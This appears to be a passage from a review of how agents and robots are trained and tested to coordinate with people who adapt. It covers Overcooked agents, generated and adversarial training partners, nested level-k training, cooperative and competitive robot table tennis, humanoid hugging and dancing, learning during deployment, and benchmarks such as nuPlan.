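Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games without having played humans in training. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. Suppose a program in a competitive game makes a move that earns it 3 points if its opponent replies perfectly. A mistake by the opponent can only improve that result, perhaps to 7. In a cooperative game, the program might choose a move that earns both players 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but they may get only 1 if the partner does something else.

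Self-play also produces private conventions, such as always keeping left in a corridor, which work only between agents that learned them together. In Coordination Ring, agents trained by self-play usually expected either clockwise or anticlockwise movement for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the upper of two pots. If the person filled the lower one, the agent stood waiting for her to deliver soup from the upper one. In the card game Hanabi, agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no human partner would guess.

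### Recorded people or varied partners?

Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid private conventions by training an agent with a human model. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, divided the recordings in two, and used behaviour cloning to build a model from each half. They used one model as the training partner and the other as the test partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies, but with the test model they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

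The researchers then had 60 people each play with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people learned to work around the other agents. In Cramped Room, for example, an agent trained by self-play kept carrying soup through one corner, and people learned to keep out of it. The test model could not learn, so these agents did worse with it than with people.

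The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games in which people made little effort to cook and mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A robot in a public place would have to cope with such people, as the shuttle at the trade fair did.

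Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human model had helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse and colleagues later showed that training with varied partners can work well without any human data. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they settle on different conventions. To vary the partners' skill, it keeps three versions of each agent: one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one fully trained. The final agent then learns a best response to all 96 partners, whose parameters stay fixed.

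The unskilled partners were essential. When tested with a human model, the final agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The final agent also outscored an agent trained with a human model, both in simulation and with 114 real people, who preferred playing with it.

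For this comparison, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the model that agents trained with. Those agents scored higher than Carroll and colleagues' agents in three kitchens and lower in two, so the model wasn't obviously worse than the earlier one. But the result shows only that variety among training partners can beat a small amount of human data.

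The case for human data is that self-play partners are all trained to maximize the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every self-play partner that learns to maximize the score will make onion soup, whatever its random starting point. A person who dislikes onions may still make tomato soup, and an agent that has never trained with a partner like her will disrupt her plan. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that some training partners should have preferences that lower their score. But a designer still has to choose those preferences, and recordings of people can reveal some that the designer would not think of.

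There is evidence that people's behaviour is too varied for a single model. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) collected 225 Overcooked games from 15 people and found that the players' actions often differed substantially from a planner's. The researchers' estimates of what each person could do improved when they compared each game with several plausible plans instead of one.

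*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) presents a method for training simulated partners that follow different conventions. Each new partner is trained to do well with a copy of itself but badly with the partners already in the collection, so it has to find another way of playing. An agent trained with these partners scored higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). People followed several conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of the situations where the conventions differed.

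### Generating partners

Researchers no longer have to choose between human data and variety. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a neural network called GAMMA learns from recorded games to generate new partners. One part of the network compresses a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarizes how the partner played. The other part uses $z$ and the partner's history so far, $h_t^p$, to predict the partner's next action, $a_t^p$. After training, the second part can act as a partner by itself:

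$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad a_t^p \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid z, h_t^p)$$

Drawing a new $z$ at random before each game produces a new partner, whose style may lie between those in the recordings. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. One option is to train GAMMA first on many simulated games and then adjust it with a few games played by people.

Most randomly drawn partners may be easy to play with, so the agent learns little from them. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore added an adversary that searches for values of $z$ that cause trouble. Their method, GOAT, scores each partner $\pi_z$ by its *regret*, the difference between how well it does with its own copy and how well it does with the agent being trained, $\pi_R$:

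$$\text{regret}(z) = J(\pi_z, \pi_z) - J(\pi_z, \pi_R)$$

Suppose one partner scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the agent, while another scores 20 with its copy and 15 with the agent. The adversary picks the first partner because its regret, the gap between the two scores, is 60 rather than 5, so the agent has more to learn from it. The second partner scores lower with the agent mostly because it is incompetent. The adversary can choose only partners that the generative model can produce, which keeps it from inventing one that simply sabotages every game. In live tests with people, GOAT outperformed five earlier methods.

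### New tests with people in 2026

In most Overcooked research, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, whereas a robot often loses sight of the people around it. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a similar game about making burritos, in which each player sees only a window of seven by seven squares. Their agent keeps estimating where its partner is and what the partner will do next, even when the partner is out of view. Sixty-six people each played for two minutes with this agent and with versions of GAMMA and GOAT adapted to the limited view. The average scores were 476 for the new agent, 370 for GOAT and 356 for GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 people found the new agent the easiest to cooperate with.

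A further experiment shows how much the training partners' behaviour matters. The researchers trained GAMMA and GOAT again in a fully visible kitchen, then tested them with simulated partners that had a limited view. Although the agents could now see everything, their scores fell from 163 to 143 for GAMMA and from 166 to 103 for GOAT. Yang and colleagues suggest that partners with a limited view may stop to search or wait, which partners with a full view don't need to do. If so, an agent trained only with full-view partners would not have learned how to respond.

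Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, gave their agent a set of five or six skills. One policy, $\pi_{hi}$, chooses a skill $z$ based on how the partner has been playing, and another, $\pi_{lo}$, carries it out. Without further incentives, the skills tend to become the same. The agent therefore earns a bonus when its actions under the chosen skill differ from its average behaviour across all skills:

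$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \bar\pi_{lo}(a \mid s) = \sum_{z'} \pi_{hi}(z' \mid s)\,\pi_{lo}(a \mid s, z')$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the agent goes clockwise under one skill and anticlockwise under another, both skills earn a bonus, but no skill earns one if the agent goes clockwise under all of them.

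The researchers compared this agent with HiPT, an earlier method that also uses skills, in tests with 24 people. They also tested both methods, along with fictitious co-play, with a human model as the partner:

| Kitchen | People: HiPT | People: new agent | Human model: fictitious co-play | Human model: HiPT | Human model: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 119 | 93 | 149 |
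| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 80 | 66 | 124 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 79 | 78 | 97 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 31 | 25 | 35 |

With people, the new agent scored 30% to 75% higher than HiPT, although the paper's text gives the gain as 22% to 47%. The study with people left out the other main competitor, fictitious co-play, which had done better than HiPT with the human model in every kitchen. It therefore isn't clear by how much the new agent would have beaten fictitious co-play.

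In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained partners by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, saved versions of them at different skill levels, and then trained the final agent with these partners in similar kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's action.

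In the test, 73 people played one short game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most likely to adapt to them. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

The new agent succeeded even though its partners were less varied than those produced by the method of Sarkar and colleagues. The researchers measured how much partners differ when they face the same situation, and the new agent's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the other method's. The new agent still adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, since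 the partner would probably add another. With an unskilled partner, it was more likely to walk to the upper pot to make sure that at least one soup started cooking.

### Partners that vary but do not change

In most of these methods, the partners' parameters stay fixed while the final agent trains. A partner with a fixed policy can still respond to the robot by stepping around it, and one with a memory can change its behaviour because of something the robot did earlier. But a partner trained by self-play has only trained with a copy of itself, which follows the same convention, so its training gave no incentive to switch conventions. Ahmad and colleagues explicitly have each partner keep to one policy for the whole game.

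A robot that trains with such partners learns to follow them, because they don't adapt to it. Strouse and colleagues intended this. The robot may not even need to tell its partners apart if it can find a compromise that works fairly well with all of them.

Following a person's lead works when she has already decided what to do. But if she is waiting to see what the robot does, both will wait, like the two level-1 agents at the doorway. A robot trained only with partners who have fixed habits also won't have learned that its own behaviour can change what a person does next time.

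*LILI*, a method that Xie, Losey and others presented in 2021, allows the partner to change. It treats the partner's strategy as a hidden variable that stays the same during one encounter but can change before the next, partly because of what the robot did. A network $E$ turns the record of the previous encounter, $\tau^{i-1}$, into an estimate of the partner's current strategy, $z^i$, which the robot's policy then takes as an input:

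$$z^i = E(\tau^{i-1}), \qquad a_R^t \sim \pi_R(\,\cdot \mid s^t, z^i)$$

The network learns which details of the last encounter matter by predicting what happens in the next one. If the office worker tends to step aside the day after the robot holds its course, $z$ should record whether it did. Because the robot maximizes its reward over many encounters, it can also learn to hold its course today so that she steps aside tomorrow. Sagheb and colleagues' variable $\phi$ serves a similar purpose, but in LILI nobody has to decide in advance what the hidden variable means. But because $z$ summarizes only the last encounter, it could miss a habit that took two weeks to form.

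LILI can learn how a partner changes only if its training partners change. Training two agents together gives each a partner that keeps adapting, but the agents again develop private conventions. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that, in repeated coordination games, no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Designers therefore have to make some assumption about how people adapt.

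### Training one level at a time

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) bases its assumption on level-k reasoning. It uses a version of Overcooked with three salads, each needing one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen. The players can't talk, so they have to settle on the same recipe by watching each other. They play several games in a row.

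Training goes through three levels:

- **Level 0** consists of hand-written policies that take no account of what the partner is doing.
- **Level 1** partners train with a set of level-0 policies. They don't know in advance which recipe the other player will make, so they have to find out and adapt.
- **Level 2** is the robot. It trains with a set of level-1 partners, whose parameters no longer change but whose behaviour still depends on what the robot does.

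Because the level below is always frozen, two agents never invent a private signal together. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, proves that such signals can't develop, but only under strong assumptions, including that some policy cooperates perfectly with every partner in the training set and that training finds the best policy. The experiments are more useful evidence. Agents that had learned together succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners but only 18.75% with strangers, and even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed with each other. For agents with nested training, success was only 5 to 28 percentage points lower with strangers than with training partners.

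Each level learned to take the role its partners did not. In 85.5% of games, level-1 agents committed to a recipe only after their level-0 partner did, typically five steps later. The level-2 robot's partners waited, so it learned to go first. It committed first in about 80% of games, and when it did, its partner adopted the same recipe 84% of the time. Robots trained by the other methods went first in only 23% to 46% of games with level-1 partners, and the resulting deadlocks caused many failures.

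In another version of the task, each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the robot also learned, in effect, to ask which ones. It picked up one ingredient and held it. Partners who could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for partners who couldn't. When the ingredient was wrong for the partner, the robot switched to a suitable recipe 61% of the time. Only 21% of the games in which it switched succeeded, but none succeeded when it failed to switch.

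In the first version of the study, the robot with nested training averaged a success rate of 0.90 with eight adaptive partners it had not met before. The next best method, a general-purpose agent with a memory of earlier games, reached 0.575, and LILI reached 0.45. But the test favoured nested training, because only that robot had trained with level-1 partners like those in the test. The other methods had trained only with level-0 partners.

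*NestRL* makes a fairer comparison by training each type of agent both ways and testing it with new level-1 partners:

| Type of agent | Trained with level-0 partners | Trained with level-1 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues' own | 63% | 82% |
| General-purpose agent with memory | 53% | 87% |
| PACE, which earns a reward for identifying its partner | 56% | 83% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

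The benefit therefore comes mainly from the training partners, not the agent's design. LILI was designed for partners with changing strategies, but it did poorly until it trained with such partners. The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested each type of agent with level-1 partners built from its own type of network.

All of these partners were simulated. *NestRL* adds a study in which 25 people played ten games with the nested robot and ten with PACE, trained by its original method. The teams completed 79.6% of their games with the nested robot and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). People also found the nested robot significantly more adaptive. This is the most direct evidence that training with adaptive partners helps with real people. It does not isolate the effect of the training partners, though, because the two robots also differed in design and nobody tested PACE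 with nested training.

The success rate rose during each series of five games with the nested robot but stayed flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues present this as the robot adapting to the person, but it could equally be the person adapting to the robot, because a robot that usually commits first is easy to follow once the person notices this. The success rate can't distinguish these explanations, but counting how often each side switched to the other's recipe after a failed game would help.

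Going first is also harmless in this game, since all three salads are worth the same to both players. In the table-carrying experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people had their own preferences, and they trusted a robot less when it always insisted on its choice. A robot trained only with level-1 partners has never practiced with a partner who insists, so it may do badly with a stubborn person. Engineers could train it with a mix of partners from different levels, but they would then need to know how common each kind of person is.

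### From a grid kitchen to a physical robot

All the tests with people described in this section took place on a screen, but there are reasons to think some of the results would apply to physical robots. The agents tested in 2026 had learned mostly or entirely from simulated partners, yet several worked better with real people than earlier agents did, so what they learned about partners was not just an artefact of the simulation. The behaviour that emerged in nested training also resembles what van Zoelen and colleagues saw when people led a physical robot on a leash, where one side would wait and the other would take the initiative. A robot does not need perfect sensors to benefit. When Yang and colleagues blacked out their agent's view in 20% of time steps, its score with simulated partners fell from 249 to 207, still well above GAMMA's 163 with a clear view.

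Santjoko and colleagues tested a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot, but only with virtual pedestrians, so their result concerns the robot's hardware more than its interactions with people.

The most worrying result is that all the methods trained in a single kitchen failed when Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in 100 new grid kitchens within the game. If an agent can't cope with a new layout in a game, there is little reason to expect it to cope with a real kitchen. Training in many different kitchens solved this problem within the game, which suggests that training has to include the kind of variation the robot will meet later. Zhang and colleagues write that a household robot able to help with chores is still science fiction.

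A grid also leaves out much of what people respond to. A cook that moves one square at a time can't veer slightly to show which cup it is reaching for, brake hesitantly or pass uncomfortably close. Nobody gets hurt in a collision, so people have less reason to be careful than around a heavy machine. The players also share a score, whereas a pedestrian and a delivery robot each have their own destination. Biswas and colleagues leave goals that only partly agree to future work. Someone who walks in front of a robot to make it brake benefits by delaying it, and a simulated partner that shares the robot's reward has no reason to learn that behavior.

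Training with simulated partners also poses practical problems. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion time steps. A physical robot would need about nine and a half years to do this at ten steps per second, the speed of the burrito game, so nearly all the training has to happen in simulation. Yang and colleagues trained their agent to guess where its partner was by checking its guesses against the simulator's record, but they note that this information may be hard to get outside a simulation.

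Finally, people had little time to form habits. They played with each agent for two minutes in the burrito study and for about 20 minutes in the study by Ahmad and colleagues. That is long enough to learn which way an agent goes around a counter, but the office worker started walking down the middle of the corridor only after more than a week of encounters.

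## Can real encounters correct the human model?

Training a good robot takes a good human model, and the reverse is also true. *i-Sim2Real* breaks this circle by starting with a crude human model and correcting it in rounds of play with real people. The task is cooperative table tennis, in which a person and a robot arm try to keep a rally going for as long as possible. The method, *Iterative-Sim-to-Real*, works like this:

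1. A player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The researchers reduce these shots to 16 numbers: the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the spot where it lands.
2. The robot practises in simulation, returning balls that the computer draws at random from within these ranges.
3. The robot plays with the same person for about two hours and keeps learning as it plays.
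4. The researchers add the person's new shots to the data, recalculate the ranges and take the robot back to step 2.

Each robot went through simulation and real play three times. The first model of each player predicted later play poorly because it was based on lobs that the researchers had asked for, from one part of the table to another. In all five players' models, the ball's highest sideways speed rose by 1.3 to 1.9 m/s after the first round of play, but by no more than 0.4 m/s after the second.

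### Longer rallies for most players

Five non-professional players, four of whom co-wrote the study, each trained their own robot. Rallies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. For comparison, the researchers trained a second robot for each player with the same amount of real play, but it trained in simulation only once, using the first human model.

The iterative method made rallies about 70% longer for the two beginners and about 175% longer for the two intermediate players, but much shorter for the one advanced player. Because the advanced player had the longest rallies, the average over all five rose by only about 9%, which is not statistically significant. The difference becomes significant without the advanced player, but that means dropping one of the five players after seeing the results.

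The researchers can't fully explain this failure, but they noticed that the advanced player's robot returned the first ball fast and with topspin. The player answered with an even faster topspin shot, which the robot then hit past the end of the table. The simulation didn't include spin, so the robot could learn about it only during real play.

In a further test, the researchers trained new robots in simulation with a refitted human model from the start, then gave them only 35% of the real playing time. With beginners and intermediate players, these robots did about as well as those that had gone through all the rounds. So the benefit came mainly from the better human model, and an engineer who had that model at the outset wouldn't need the rounds. A good guess at the model might even be enough. In a small test with one person and no real-world training, moderate ranges that the researchers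 set by hand worked about as well as the refitted ones. Very wide ranges, which prepare the robot for everything, did about 40% worse.

The robots trained with the iterative method also kept more of their performance when two of the other participants tried each robot: about 70%, compared with 30% for the other robots. These players were new to the robot they tried, but they had spent hours training their own, so the result is weaker evidence about people who have never played with a robot.

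### How people play now, and how they would respond

In the terms of Jiang and colleagues, the human model here is open-loop. Each simulated ball is independent of the last one, so the simulated player does the same thing whether the robot has just returned the ball gently or smashed it. Real players' reactions do get into the data, but only mixed together. Let $r$ be the robot's last return, $b$ the person's next shot, and $P_k(r)$ how often the robot plays each kind of return in round $k$. The shots recorded in that round then follow

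$$P_k(b) = \sum_r P(b \mid r)\, P_k(r)$$

Refitting a model to the shots alone estimates the left-hand side. Predicting what would happen if the robot changed requires $P(b \mid r)$, the person's response to each return.

Suppose a player hits hard after 10% of slow returns and 70% of fast ones. If the robot plays 20% of its returns fast, 22% of the player's shots will be hard. If further training led the robot to play 60% of its returns fast, the player would hit hard 46% of the time. A model with a single rate fitted to the earlier shots would still predict 22% until the next round corrected it. A model with a separate rate for each kind of return would predict 46% straight away. But it would also fail if the player got used to fast returns and hit hard less often after them, because the player's rates would have changed.

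This omission matters little in table tennis. The robot can see the ball coming before it chooses a stroke, so the human model only has to supply suitable balls for practice. At a doorway, a robot may have to commit to an action before it knows whether the person will wait. It would learn little from a model that correctly includes both people who wait and people who go but does not relate either response to the robot's actions.

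### When do the rounds settle?

The researchers took the shrinking changes in the ranges as a sign that the human model was converging. The beginners' performance supports this, since their rallies stopped getting longer after the second round, but the intermediate players still improved in the third. The ranges are also a weak test of convergence, because each round adds to the old data instead of replacing it. Apart from the removal of outliers, the ranges can only widen, and they will tend to widen less each time. They could therefore look settled while the player was still changing how often she used each shot.

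Perdomo and colleagues' work on performative prediction suggests that repeatedly refitting the human model should converge if people change only a little when the robot does. Cooperative table tennis is a favourable case because the player is trying to send balls that the robot can return, whereas an opponent tries to send balls that it can't.

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested this harder case in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*. Over three months, they completed seven rounds of training and play for rallies, with more than 50 opponents. Their simulation replayed the starting conditions of real shots with small random changes, instead of drawing each value separately from a range. This avoided combinations of values that people rarely produce. The robot practised more on the kinds of ball it tended to miss, and its performance was still improving after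 the seventh round.

The robot then played 29 new opponents and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but none of the more advanced ones. It won every first game against beginners and intermediate players. By the second game, the more skilled intermediate players had begun to find its weaknesses, especially underspin, which made up only 9% of the recorded rally shots. The robot returned about half of the balls hit to it with some underspin and almost none of those hit with a lot. Players who mentioned underspin when describing their tactics in the later games were significantly more likely to have won, but they were also more skilled, which may explain part of the difference.

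An eighth round would have added more underspin to the training data, but opponents could then have exploited another weakness. Training could not have fixed some of the robot's weaknesses. A built-in limit kept the paddle away from the table, which made very low balls difficult to hit, and the arm could not reach balls that landed close to the net.

A loop like this may eventually cover every kind of shot people play, because the table and the human body limit what is possible. It is less likely to settle on how often people play each kind, as long as they keep learning what the robot can't return.

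### Humanoids trained on recordings of two people

Researchers working on humanoid robots often skip the first encounters with people and start from recordings of two people together. Maluleke, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in *Social Humanoid* that no dataset captures natural interaction between people and humanoids. They therefore converted existing motion recordings into 260 hours of simulated interaction, replacing one person in each scene with a robot and adjusting the other person's pose so the two could still touch. Their model predicts the person's next movements along with the robot's, so it can represent one side responding to the other. But it learned those responses from recordings of people interacting with other people.

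*CoDance* and *REACT*, both from October 2026, use recordings to build a training partner. *CoDance* (Chen, Jia and Chen, 2026) started with one 9.7-second video of two people dancing. One dancer's motion became a reference for the robot. A simulated figure replayed the other dancer's motion, forwards in some training clips and backwards in others. The robot observed the figure's pelvis and knees and earned a reward for keeping its feet half a metre from the figure's feet.

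A video contains no information about forces, so Chen and colleagues generated them separately. The simulated partner's arms passed through the robot, while a computed force acted on one or both of the robot's wrists:

$$f = K_{\text{env}}\,(x^* - x)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the wrist, $x^*$ is the point the force pulls it towards, and $K_{\text{env}}$ is the stiffness of this imaginary spring. The robot learned to give way by a distance that depends on its own stiffness setting. At the setting used with a real person, 140 N/m, a pull of 14 N should move its hand by 10 cm.

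To check that the robot was following its partner and not just replaying the dance, Chen and colleagues changed what it observed. They did this with two versions of the policy, which differed in how they learned the style of the footwork:

| Partner's motion, as the robot observed it | Trials completed | Foot error after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 99.6% and 99.7% | 6 and 7 cm |
| Masked | 0% and 0% | 42 and 43 cm |
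| Reversed in time | 28.6% and 24.3% | 27 and 26 cm |

In the masked test, Chen and colleagues replaced the partner's coordinates with zeros, which in effect put the partner inside the robot's own pelvis. The robot had never received such an input and might have failed for that reason alone, so the test is less informative than it looks. The reversed test is fairer because training had included partners moving in both directions, and only the mismatch with the robot's own reference dance was new. The results show that the robot uses its observations of its partner but still depends heavily on the partner moving as in the recording.

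Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, present REACT, which learns hugs, handshakes, high-fives, linked arms and pats on the back. Its simulated partner has a solid body whose joints follow a recording through *proportional-derivative control*. In its usual form, this gives each joint a torque of

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{rec}} - q) + k_d\,(\dot q_{\text{rec}} - \dot q)$$

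where $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded angle at that moment, the dots mark speeds, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the joint corrects itself. If the robot pushes the partner's arm aside, the arm pushes back and then returns to the recorded movement.

Neither partner chooses how to respond to the robot. CoDance's figure keeps walking along its recorded path whatever the robot does. REACT's partner gives way to a push like a sprung door, but it never steps back because a hug has gone on too long. The researchers varied the recordings' speed and starting time, sometimes slowing parts to half speed, so the robot practised with slower partners, but never with one that slowed down in response to it.

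A robot that squeezes too hard would therefore learn nothing from its partner's behaviour. Shibata and colleagues compensate with a rule in the reward that favours contact forces between 5 and 50 N and penalizes contact in the wrong places. This rule covers one important reason a person might object, but the designers had to think of that reason themselves.

The REACT robot, using only its own sensors, succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with real people. Twenty-one of those successes were hugs, pats and linked arms, in which the person stood still. The other 10 came from 20 trials of handshakes and high-fives, in which the person moved a hand. These trials counted as successes if the robot brought its hand within about 15 cm of the person's. The researchers leave to future work how the robot should safely break off contact when somebody pulls away.

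CoDance's robot danced with one person three times, for 13, 39 and 39 seconds, without falling. A video shows what happened when the person paused, but Chen and colleagues report no measurements. A pause probably conflicts less with the reference dance than a reversal does, so the robot may cope with short pauses. Resisting or changing direction is closer to the reversed test, in which about three quarters of the trials failed.

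### Recording people with a robot in the room

The alternative is to record people with an actual robot. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 164 hours of recordings, in 10,563 episodes, of a person and a two-armed robot working at the same table. A human operator controlled the robot remotely because no policy was good enough yet. Using an operator in place of a policy is another way to break the circle, besides simulating the person with a model.

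The operators followed strict rules. Each side could act only after seeing what the other did. Otherwise, the robot's operator might reach for an object before the person had pointed to it, and a policy could not learn why. If a collision was about to happen, the operator pulled the robot's arms back. The people varied their working speed so that the robot would have to match it.

Song and colleagues compared policies trained on these recordings with policies trained on recordings of the robot working alone. Success improved most in tasks where the person and the robot worked side by side and the robot had to yield. Each condition had only 20 trials, all with the same person.

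The recordings, though, show how people behave around a robot whose skilled operator always retreats. A learned policy will be clumsier, and people may keep their distance or stop to watch it. The people in the recordings were also following a script for each task, which leaves less room for their own habits.

*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) reports this mismatch between two robots. The first robot had trained with a partner that a person was helping, and this partner was more compliant than the second robot was when acting alone. The researchers let the two robots work together, had a person step in when the first one made mistakes, and retrained it on 24 corrected runs in addition to the original 56. The correction was needed even though the second robot's policy was fixed. A human partner might have changed again in the meantime.

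The main drawback of such data is the time it takes to collect. Training and evaluating the robots in *i-Sim2Real* took about 20 hours per person, and the play needed to train one robot took about six. D'Ambrosio and colleagues decided that fine-tuning with people was too slow for competitive play, since six hours with each of 50 opponents would have taken 300 hours. They instead improved the simulation so that the robot could play real matches without fine-tuning, and used the matches only to collect new shots.

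Safety precautions also leave gaps in the data, because an operator who always pulls the robot back never records how people react when it keeps approaching. Researchers could collect these reactions by running the robot at low speed, as Soni and Fox did, but people may be bolder when a collision seems harmless.

### Updating the robot during use

A robot that kept learning after its release could add every encounter to its training data. Several recent methods do this, mostly for robots that handle objects. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a person takes over when the robot needs help, and the system keeps training on both the robot's actions and the person's. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also treats the robot's last few actions before a takeover as examples of what to avoid. *ORPA* (2026) leaves the original policy unchanged and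 trains a small add-on that adjusts the robot's movements in response to human feedback.

In these methods, the person teaches the robot. A takeover shows that the robot was doing something wrong, and often what it should have done, but not how a passer-by would have responded if the robot had carried on. Taking over is also a human response to the robot. Someone who has come to trust the robot may step in later than she used to, which would change the training data even if the robot made the same mistakes.

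*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) resumes training when a *digital twin*, a continuously updated simulation of the workplace, detects a change in the surroundings. A person then gives a few new demonstrations. A moved table is easy to detect, but a worker's new habit would be harder because the workplace could look the same until she acted on it.

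A robot can also adjust to people without retraining, by updating what it believes about them. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' robot had 13 strokes for rallies and kept a preference score $H$ for each, which it revised after every shot according to whether the ball landed on the table. Among the strokes on its shortlist, it chose stroke $i$ with probability

$$p_i \propto e^{H_i + R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the stroke's estimated success rate with that kind of ball. If an opponent learns to exploit one stroke and its score falls by 1, its odds against any other stroke fall by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Against intermediate players, the robot did worse in the second game and better again in the third, which the researchers attribute to this adjustment. The players were changing between games as well, so the scores alone can't show how much of the recovery was the robot's doing.

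*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) presents a robot that helps a person who switches goals halfway through a task. The robot tracks several possible explanations for her recent actions and checks whether each still fits one of its policies for pursuing a goal. When it detects a switch, it reconsiders which past actions are still relevant, then chooses actions that help her while encouraging her to reveal the new goal. In a cooking task with up to 30 recipes, it settled on the new goal quickly and finished sooner than three comparable methods. It can recognize only goals it already has policies for, so it could not follow a cook who switched from pancakes to a dish it had never learned.

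Another problem is that retraining during use changes the robot that people have got used to. *Training in Deployment* installs updates only between episodes, so the robot doesn't change in the middle of a task. But the office worker who walks down the middle of the corridor could still meet a robot one morning that no longer always brakes, with nothing to warn her of the change.

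## How can a test show whether a robot copes with people who adapt?

Before changing how a robot drives, an engineer should find out how people will respond. Trials with people are slow, so most tests use a stand-in for the person. These stand-ins differ in how much of a person's behavior they can reproduce.

### One doorway, four tests

Suppose a delivery robot and an office worker approach a doorway from opposite sides. The robot rolls forward slowly. If she slows down within a second, it goes through first. Otherwise it stops and lets her pass. The same policy could do well in some tests and badly in others:

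| Test | What the person can do | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeat a recorded walk | She never slows down, so the robot always stops. It passes the test. |
| Simulated person who reacts | Follow a rule that takes the robot into account | She slows down whenever the robot comes near, so it goes first. It passes, and quickly. |
| Human proxy | Act as people did in recordings of the task | She slows down to see what the robot will do, then both go at once. It sometimes fails. |
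| Live participant | Anything, including forming new habits | On the first day she slows down and the robot passes. Two weeks later she has learned that it stops for anybody who keeps walking, and at busy times it hardly gets through. |

A good robot can also fail a replay test. If it goes first because any real person at that distance would slow down, the recorded figure will still walk straight into it. A test includes adaptation only if it is live and the same person comes back.

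### The same planners in replayed and reactive traffic

nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, can run the same scenes in two modes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces it, explains that the other cars either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the car in front. The designers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive, because they are often uncooperative and hard to model. The reactive mode therefore leaves out the people a delivery robot would mostly meet.

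Each planner gets a score out of 100 for things such as making progress and avoiding collisions. *MDG* (2025) and *CaRL* (2025) report scores in both modes. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a model that had learned from recordings how cars react, and tested planners on a set of harder scenes.

| Planner | Scenes | Replayed traffic | Traffic that follows the rule | Traffic with learned reactions |
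|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Standard | 75.6 | 77.3 | |
| PDM-Closed | Standard | 92.8 | 92.1 | |
| CaRL | Standard | 91.3 | 90.6 | |
| PDM-Closed | Hard | | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | Hard | | 60.3 | 73.4 |

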